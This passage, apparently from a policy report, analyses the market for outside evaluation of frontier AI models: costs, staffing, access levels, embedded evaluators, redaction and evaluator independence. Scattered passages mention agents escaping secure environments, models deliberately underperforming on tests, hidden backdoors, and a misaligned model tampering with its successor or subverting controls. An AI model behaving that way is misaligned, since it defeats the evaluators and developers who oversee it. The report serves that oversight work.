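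Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the money as a commitment. Anthropic's own wording, "expect to invest", is weaker. According to the report, both companies also plan similar arrangements with other evaluators and developers. If they do, Accenture could supply evaluations to developers generally, and Castell, the imaginary developer, could hire the same practice that tests Anthropic's models.

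Accenture has thousands of consultants who know how businesses use AI, which should help it test for harms that appear only when models are in use. It has less of a record in virology or loss of control and will have to hire or train specialists in both. It is also a large commercial partner of Anthropic, which said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude under a separate deal.

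### What an evaluation costs

Developers and evaluators keep nearly all their contract prices secret. FAR.AI announced its EU contract without a price, and Anthropic and Accenture disclosed a five-year total but no fee for individual evaluations. METR does not charge developers, so its assessments have no market price.

One of the few public funding figures is a $37,000 grant, recorded in March 2025 in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025). It paid for a small part of the evaluation work, which was to measure how a group of experts, working together, performed on SecureBio's existing Virology Capabilities Test. An industry-backed fund had supported the test's development, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

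Wages give a rough lower limit on the cost of an evaluation. Transluce has advertised for an engineer to evaluate models' behaviour at $310,000 to $500,000 a year. At 220 working days a year, a 20-day evaluation by that engineer costs $28,000 to $45,000 in salary. A team of three would cost $85,000 to $136,000, before computing, security, or the months spent writing the tests. Salaries in London are generally lower, but a company that pays $50,000 for a full evaluation by an American team is probably getting either fewer days of work than it thinks or a subsidy from the team's donors.

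### Buyers who have no legal duty

Charitable foundations are the most important voluntary buyers of evaluations. Their grants fund work that developers receive free or below cost. They have kept several evaluators operating, but they make it hard for a new company to enter the market, because it has to charge for what METR provides for free.

Insurers have a stronger commercial reason to buy evaluations than most of their customers. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies that have built products on Castell's model Heron, for up to $1 million each. One serious fault in Heron could bring $200 million of claims in the same month. A $300,000 evaluation would cost the insurer $1,500 per policy, whereas no single policyholder would spend $300,000 to protect against a $1 million loss. Transluce already advises insurers on using independent evaluations. But an insurer can instead exclude AI losses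 from its policies, which costs less than any test.

Investors in Castell would lose money if the Commission ordered Heron off the market, so they too might want an outside opinion. But investors usually have to decide quickly and can't test an unreleased model without Castell's consent, so many will settle for reading evaluations that someone else has paid for. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates uses Transluce's Docent, but that tool analyses how agents behave, not whether a developer's shares are worth buying.

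Procurement offices have more leverage because they can make an evaluation a condition of the contract. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. They argue that these organisations need evidence about their own use of AI more than about a model's general abilities. A hospital buying a note-taking tool wants to know how often it gets a dose wrong, which a virology score doesn't measure. This private demand may therefore become very large without adding much to the supply of tests for catastrophic risks. It could even reduce that supply if the same engineers can earn more by testing note-taking tools.

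### How many teams the Code requires

A rough estimate for the Code assumes that ten providers each release two models a year that don't qualify for an exemption. It also assumes that each model needs an evaluation for each of the Code's four specified risks, and that each evaluation takes one team 20 business days.

10 providers × 2 models × 4 risks = 80 evaluations

80 evaluations × 20 days = 1,600 team-days

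At 220 working days a year, that is enough work for 7.3 full-time teams. At three people per team, the whole market needs 22 people, fewer than METR's technical staff. Doubling any one of the factors doubles the result.

| Assumptions | Evaluations a year | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|
| 5 providers, 1 model each, 20 days | 20 | 1.8 |
| 10 providers, 2 models each, 10 days | 80 | 3.6 |
| 10 providers, 2 models each, 20 days | 80 | 7.3 |
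| The same, but teams spend half their time on other work | 80 | 14.5 |
| 15 providers, 4 models each, 20 days | 240 | 21.8 |
| 15 providers, 4 models each, 40 days | 240 | 43.6 |

The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third, because evaluators also have to write new tests, negotiate contracts and draft reports, and the non-profits regard research as their main work. The ten-day version also has some basis in practice, since Apollo Research once advertised for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks".

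Apollo Research reported in November 2026 that a pilot with OpenAI involved six evaluators for four months, or about 440 person-days if all six worked on it full-time. This is close to the basic estimate, in the middle of the range, of 480 person-days for one provider's eight evaluations. The agreement is partly luck, because the pilot also covered training and internal use, but it suggests that the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

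Placing evaluators with developers permanently would take far more people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has brought six METR staff into its offices. If ten developers each wanted six evaluators all year, they would need 60, nearly three times the basic figure.

### Busy months and scarce experts

The market needs at least eight teams, more than the average of seven, because not every team can test for every risk. Each of the four risks accounts for 20 of the 80 evaluations, which is work for 1.8 teams, so each speciality needs at least two. CBRN may need more, because an expert on viruses is seldom an expert on nerve agents.

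Launches that fall close together cause a worse problem. Suppose five developers finish new models in the same month, and there are two biology teams that can each test one model a month. The fifth developer waits two months for its evaluation to start. It can delay its launch, press for a quicker test, or argue that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator and claim the Code's exemption. Persuasion specialists may be idle during those months, but they can't do biology evaluations.

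This can happen even if developers don't copy one another's timing. If 20 launches fall at random across the eleven 20-day periods in a working year, any given period has about a 27 percent chance of containing three or more. Two teams per risk would then be too few in roughly three periods a year. Four teams per risk would cut the chance of a shortage in any given period to 3 percent, but that would require 16 teams, each with evaluations to run only 45 percent of the time.

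When donors fund evaluators' research, they in effect pay for the 55 percent of evaluators' time not spent testing. A company that relies on fees would have to charge about twice the cost of its testing days or find other customers for the quiet months. Developers could reduce peaks in demand by booking evaluators early and giving them near-final versions to prepare on, though late changes to a model would need retesting.

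### Whether mandates create supply

Supporters of compulsory evaluation can argue that supply will follow demand, as it did when governments began to require financial audits. Some evidence from AI supports this. Apollo changed its legal form because it expected more customers, and Accenture entered the market while regulators were pressing developers for outside scrutiny. But neither case isolates the effect of a legal requirement. The Accenture deal also followed a series of incidents in which agents escaped secure environments, and an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in evaluators.

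Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. At the salaries Transluce has advertised, wages for the 80 evaluations in the basic estimate would total $7 million to $11 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest about $400 million a year, at least 35 times as much, although their plans go well beyond the EU's requirements.

Qualified people are much harder to find. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes. In the short run, extra money may mostly raise salaries or move researchers between employers. If Castell's best safety researcher leaves to join an evaluator, outside testing improves but Castell's own testing gets worse.

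This supports the opposing view that mandates can raise demand faster than supply and lower the quality of evaluations. If demand doubled to 160 evaluations while the number of teams stayed at eight, each evaluation would get 11 days instead of 20, even if the teams did nothing else. Shorter tests miss dangerous abilities more often, so a report that finds none would be weaker evidence of safety. Every model would still have a report, so counting reports would not reveal the shortage.

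Kalkar and colleagues cite accounts of developers who demanded results on very tight deadlines even when outside testing was still voluntary. The Code's example of 20 business days may therefore give evaluators more time than they had before. A mandate lowers quality mainly when it requires a report without setting requirements for the time, access or skill behind it.

Supply will also respond to demand faster for some kinds of evaluation than for others. Automated cyber tests can cover more models once the software exists. Consultancies can retrain staff to check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, which is most of what the Illinois audit requires. Biological and loss-of-control evaluations depend on people with years of specialised experience, so the EU is most likely to run short of evaluators in these areas. The Code also weakens the incentive to train new evaluators by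 exempting developers that cannot find one.

A larger workforce could still overlook the same risks. Kalkar and colleagues draw on research describing a possible "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter. Training biologists, auditors and social scientists to test models would do more to broaden these ideas than hiring more former employees of the same few companies.

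### Where the capacity is

Evaluation capacity is also concentrated in high-income countries. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. The projects included safety tests, language benchmarks and medical studies, and all of them relied on grants, free credits or other temporary resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, used five short-term sources of computing, each of which required a separate application. None of the projects documented a permanent evaluation facility with its own computers, a standing team and funding for several years.

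More computers alone wouldn't make AI evaluation in Africa independent. A Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, but none of those hospitals designed the evaluation or analysed the results. Adan and colleagues rated only two projects as highly independent, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by South African universities. In both, African teams controlled the resources as well as the design. Projects in which they controlled only the design were rated partially independent at most. Twelve cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the link between resources and independence is partly built into the definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

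No project documented access to a proprietary model before its release. However skilled these teams were, they couldn't have supplied the pre-release evaluations that the Code requires unless a developer had given them access.

The government institutes' joint exercises divided the work similarly. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, is a member with no documented runs in the three published exercises, so national income can't fully explain why some members have none. Adan and colleagues couldn't tell from the records whether either country had chosen its role.

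The concentration affects the quality of the results. In the 2025 exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenyan staff could read the Kiswahili answers but worked with scoring tools that the lead institute had built. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with few digital resources. They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing.

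## What access evaluators get and what they may publish

Even a well-staffed evaluator can learn only as much about a model as the developer's access allows. The EU's Code of Practice sets fairly detailed terms for access, but Appendix 3.5, its clause on outside evaluators, gives them no right to publish. Developers and evaluators have had to negotiate publication terms in their own agreements, and these terms vary widely.

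### Six kinds of access

Castell, the imaginary developer, can give a laboratory several kinds of access to its model, Heron. The version of the model matters most in tests of misuse. The version customers use refuses dangerous requests, so a laboratory that tests it measures Heron's refusals as much as its ability to carry out those requests. Developers often also have a "helpful-only" version, which answers nearly every request.

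Internals are the numbers inside the model. They include activations, which Heron computes as it processes a prompt; logits, its raw scores for each possible next token; and gradients, which show how a small change to the model would change its output. Information covers documents and data about Heron, such as its system prompt (its standing instructions), its training data and Castell's own test results. Time, computing budget and staff determine how much the laboratory can do with this access.

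More of one kind of access rarely makes up for too little of another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even a full copy of the training data may not expose a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), which is easier to find in the model's internals. Extra documents also help little when evaluators have no time to read them, although good information can partly offset a short deadline.

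### The terms in Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code covers all six kinds of access, and Appendix 3.5 applies the same terms to external evaluators. The Code requires adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of the time for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. The computing budget must allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Evaluators must have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. The developer may rely on the evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff.

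Much of this depends on what is "appropriate" for the risk and the method. A version of Heron without refusals is probably adequate for a test of virology knowledge, even if Castell withholds the activations. Withholding them is harder to defend if the laboratory suspects that Heron is deliberately underperforming, because activations are one of the few ways to check. If Castell has never made a helpful-only version, it need not train one, since the Code mentions such a version only "if it exists". But if Castell has an earlier version with fewer safeguards, it can't hand over the finished product instead. If Castell retrains Heron on day 15 of 20, the laboratory gets only five days with the model that customers will use. The 20-day example doesn't settle whether that is enough.

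Evaluators have often had less time than this. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. However, METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so the short test period mattered less than Anthropic's candour.

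The Code also forbids developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test runs without express permission, and the Commission can demand the same protection when it tests a model itself. This keeps the test questions private but removes a safety check, since Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching records of old test runs. If the developer keeps no records, the evaluator needs to keep and search its own.

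### Access levels and what they can support

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. Suppose three laboratories, one with each level of access, test whether Heron could help a beginner make a known pathogen, and all three find no meaningful help.

| Level | What the laboratory receives | What the clean result can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without refusals; written reasoning; basic information; at least 20 business days | Heron gave no meaningful help with the prompts and tools the laboratory tried |
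| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls, responses of the safety filters and a fuller account of Castell's own tests | Heron would probably give no meaningful help even after retraining of the kind the laboratory tried |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, direct access to the filters and Castell's full test reports; more than 20 business days | Heron is probably not hiding the ability, and Castell's own results are consistent with that |

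Token probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If Heron gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a laboratory at AL1 needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A laboratory at AL2 can calculate the answer's probability in one pass by multiplying the probabilities Heron assigns to each token, but only if it knows which answer to look for and the interface lets it score an answer it supplies.

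The Code accepts three standards as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and consider AL1 the minimum for signatories. They think developers can already provide AL2. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3's full access to internals on a closed model. They relied on public information, so actual practice may have been better or worse than they thought.

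The levels are useful shorthand, but a company should still list what it provided. AL1 and AL2 both start at 20 business days, so time hardly distinguishes them. None of the levels specifies a computing budget. A laboratory with AL3 access and money for 50 runs may learn less about Heron than one with AL1 access and money for 50,000.

Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), grade the assurance that an audit of a developer can give, which is broader than access. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At the lowest level, the laboratory could conclude that the Heron it examined in November gave no meaningful help, provided Castell supplied the right model and honest records. At the highest level, the conclusion would not depend on that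 condition, and the laboratory could keep it up to date. A month-long test with AL3 access could therefore still give fairly low assurance if the laboratory could not check that the model it studied was the one Castell released.

### Security and trade secrets

Criminals would want a version of Heron without safeguards, and a small laboratory may be easier to break into than Castell. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security.

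Deeper access can also reveal how a developer builds its models. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from its token probabilities. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, which is a concern when the same few organisations test everybody's models.

Technical precautions protect fairly well against theft. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the developer's servers, or they can work in the developer's offices on accounts that expire. The Code also still requires developers to run background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased parameters. Precautions can't erase what an evaluator has learned, so developers also rely on confidentiality agreements.

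These reasons justify limits on publication more easily than limits on access. Castell can vet six evaluators and require them to keep its secrets, but it can't do this with the readers of a public report, who include its competitors. A developer that takes secrecy seriously might therefore reasonably show evaluators a lot but let them publish much less.

### Evaluators inside the company

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a November notice for an AI Office workshop, describes embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

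Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model alone. Embedded evaluators could therefore cover the internal use that the Code's rules on outside evaluation may miss.

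In an early trial from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In September, after the summer's incidents, company leaders called for something more permanent. An open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomed statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

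1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance by suing or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

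Anthropic came closest to meeting the fifth condition. In October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement it compared to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

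OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and accepts that the agreements may satisfy the White House Accord, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged on 12 September.

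Whether a limited scope matters depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce can probably judge this if it sees the tests and their results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with a harder question, which is whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If models did this in only one part of OpenAI's operations and Apollo could examine a randomly chosen 30 percent, there would be a 70 percent chance that Apollo would not examine that part.

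Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The article added that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo had no right to explain those limits, it might have had to publish an inconclusive report without saying why.

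### Veto, redaction and delay

METR worked with Anthropic under two quite different sets of publication terms in the autumn of 2026. For the Mythos 5.1 test in September, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

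A veto can mislead readers even if the developer seldom uses it. If Castell vetoed one of five reviews, the public would see the other four, each truthfully stating that Castell had removed nothing, and would never learn of the fifth. Redaction does less harm if the evaluator can disclose it, because readers then know that something is missing and can ask how much the conclusions depend on it.

OpenAI may redact confidential information and can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. Delay is sensible for a security flaw that engineers need time to fix, but if the finding concerns a model due for release next week, the public would learn about the danger only after the launch. The AI Evaluator Forum would accept only a "time-limited redaction process" that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This could mean either that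 the developer must finish its review by a deadline or that the redactions themselves must expire. Expiry would give readers much more information when the redactions cover trade secrets, which lose value as rivals catch up.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. She argues that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She adds that published evidence lets outsiders spot evaluators that are incompetent or too friendly to developers, and lets companies copy one another's safety methods. Cotra concedes that the need to protect intellectual property makes complete openness impossible. Developers fear that rivals could learn about their training methods from the same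 reports that teach them about safety.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

This conflict became acute on 5 November 2026, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on site, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. That is almost 140 person-days, more than twice the 60 that three people would spend on a 20-day evaluation.

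In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

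Readers can still examine part of the case. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These figures are good evidence that progress on benchmarks has sped up, but they don't establish whether the increase is modest or large. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

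For other conclusions readers depend much more on METR's judgement. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Here a reader has a verdict without the argument for it, and can only ask how reliable such verdicts are:

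odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if it is true ÷ chance of this verdict if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that there is no serious bottleneck, and METR then reports that there is none. If METR is four times as likely to report this when it is true as when it is false, the reader should now be 80 percent confident that it is true. If METR is only twice as likely, the reader should be 67 percent confident. A reader with the full evidence could estimate this ratio from the quality of METR's reasoning, but a reader without it has to use METR's track record.

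METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The review shows that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. It also shows that publishing only an evaluator's verdict can mislead, since a reader who saw only METR's agreement would have thought the report sound.

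Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. That is plausible, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also cautions that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so it may have shaped METR's view without settling the question.

Deep access also produced a finding that was published despite redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. An evaluator with only the public report could not have discovered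 how uncertain Anthropic was. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious reason and not only a commercial one, because if the evidence reveals how to make AI research faster, publishing it could increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and the public can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut. Someone who is neither Anthropic nor a competitor could check. Mowshowitz considers the redactions acceptable in exchange for the report and suggests that Congress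 subpoena the full version.

### The AI Office's January workshop

The AI Office will discuss these questions in an online workshop in January 2027. On access, it asks whether embedded evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, how long they should stay, and how to resolve disputes if they need to widen an investigation. On publication, it asks on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should state what is missing and whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. It also asks which systemic risks embedded evaluation suits best. That question is reasonable, because evaluators who spent months inside Castell would learn little about how Heron affects voters.

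The workshop could influence what the Code requires without changing its text, because signatories must often match the state of the art, and the Office is asking experts what that is for embedded evaluation. If the Office concludes that employee-like access is now normal for the most capable models, Castell would find it harder to argue that ten days of API access is adequate.

METR's agreement with Anthropic lets the developer remove evidence but not conceal the removal, which is a workable approach to redaction. Illinois will similarly require developers to describe and justify what they cut from published audits, as far as secrecy allows. The AI Office could go further and ask for the unredacted report, since it can demand documents from providers. It would then have to protect any secrets in the report as carefully as the evaluators do.

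## Who pays evaluators and what makes them independent

An evaluator with deep access and the right to publish may still judge a developer too leniently. It may depend on the developer for money or future access. Its staff may have friends at the company or hope to work there. These pressures need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of independence.

### Four kinds of independence

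An evaluator is financially independent if its income and assets don't depend on what it finds. It is managerially independent if nobody with a stake in the result can appoint, direct or dismiss the people doing the work. It is operationally independent if it can get the models, computers and data it needs without the developer's continuing goodwill. It is intellectually independent if its staff would follow the evidence even to a conclusion their friends, funders and colleagues would dislike.

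Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and civil servants run it, so it is financially and managerially independent of developers. It isn't operationally independent, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026.

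METR has the same weakness, although its money is private. It doesn't charge developers, and in August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how METR deliberately spread its funding across several donors, and argues that this left it with a problem of access instead. SE Gyges (2026) argues more harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

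Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is more independent in its management than in its funding. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, which started with $130 million over six years, and that the Board relies wholly on Meta to top up the trust. But Meta can't remove a member on its own, because separate trustees with fixed terms must consent before a member's contract ends.

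Intellectual independence is the hardest to check. SE Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics attack evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of AI safety. Friendships might make an evaluator too trusting of a company's staff, and sharing the movement's worldview might also make the same evaluator too quick to expect catastrophe.

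Anthropic states that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the condition on operational dependence would exclude every embedded evaluator, since they all work on their host's systems and need its permission to stay.

### Does payment by the developer bias results?

The argument that it does has four premises.

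1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The developer gains from favourable findings.
3. The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again.
4. The evaluator can lean towards favourable findings with little risk that anyone will notice.

If all four are true, reports will on average make models look safer than they are. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit rating agencies as a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

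Some evaluators, such as METR, take no fee, which weakens the first premise but does not refute it. The developer still decides who gets access to an unreleased model, and that access may be worth more to a research group than a fee.

One objection to the second premise is that a developer has good reasons to want the truth. If Castell, the imaginary developer, releases a dangerous model, it may face lawsuits and lose customers. But this gives Castell more reason to want accurate private advice than an accurate public report, and even the private incentive is too weak when others would bear most of the harm. Suppose Heron, Castell's frontier model, has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and Castell would have to pay $500 million of that. The expected damage is $100 million, but Castell's share is only $5 million. If fixing the problem means a month's delay that costs $50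 million, Castell is better off with a clean report.

The third premise leaves out reputation. An evaluator known for flattering its clients can't sell its reports, because nobody will believe them. But credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect and still issued bad ratings, and AI evaluators get less feedback than they did. Bad mortgage ratings eventually become obvious because mortgages default in large numbers, while a careless test for biological risk may never be discovered. Evaluators of frontier models also have perhaps a dozen possible customers, so losing one could cost them a large share of their revenue.

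An evaluator can stop after three days of prompting when ten would have found more, and everything in its report will still be true. This can happen even though few scientists would invent data and others can sometimes reproduce the scores.

Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can bias the public record by shopping for an auditor. Suppose Heron is dangerous and each laboratory has a probability q of missing the danger. If Castell hires n laboratories, whose errors are independent, and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting a clean report is

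1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 30 percent, Castell's chance is 30 percent with one laboratory and 66 percent with three. The EU's Code of Practice makes this harder, since signatories must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators. But if an evaluation was going badly, Castell could end it before there was a report to send. Developers could close this gap by registering each evaluation before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

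### The Gujarat audit trial

The best experimental evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now.

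The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers, working with the regulator, randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

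Reports under the old system were largely false, with readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors joining it.

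Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

### What carries over to AI

The trial directly supports the third and fourth premises. Auditors who needed repeat business misreported a physical quantity that anyone with the right instrument could measure again. AI evaluators have more room for judgement than the auditors did. But good evaluators are scarce and many have donor income, so they can risk annoying a client in a way that a small pollution auditor couldn't. The bias in AI evaluation is probably smaller than in Gujarat, though nobody has measured it.

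Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be difficult. Random assignment works well with dozens of interchangeable auditors, but the EU may have only two or three teams able to test for biological risk. If one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, at most one team is left. A public body could still choose the team, which would at least stop the developer from shopping around.

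Repeat checks carry over better. A second team could test the same saved version of Heron with the same tools and time, and try to beat the first team's score. If the first team reported 10 percent on a set of virology tasks and the second reaches 40 percent, the first probably didn't try hard enough. Castell would have to keep the tested version available, which costs little compared with training it.

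The checks must be frequent enough to deter leniency. Suppose a lenient report would bring a laboratory $500,000 in extra profit from repeat business. If one report in five is checked, and a check exposes leniency half the time, the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of being exposed. Exposure would then have to cost it more than $5 million to outweigh the gain. That might deter a large consultancy with a reputation to lose, but a start-up may not have $5 million to lose. If every report were checked, a loss of just over $1 million would be enough.

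The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that punished serious violations, so honest readings had consequences. Most AI evaluations have no pass mark. More truthful reports would still inform the AI Office, but they would make models safer only if the office or the developers acted on them.

The trial also introduced most of its changes together, so it is good evidence for the package but much weaker evidence for any one part, such as central payment without repeat checks.

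### Who could pay

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator gains by pleasing its customer |
| Government | Government | Budgets are small, and developers may refuse access |
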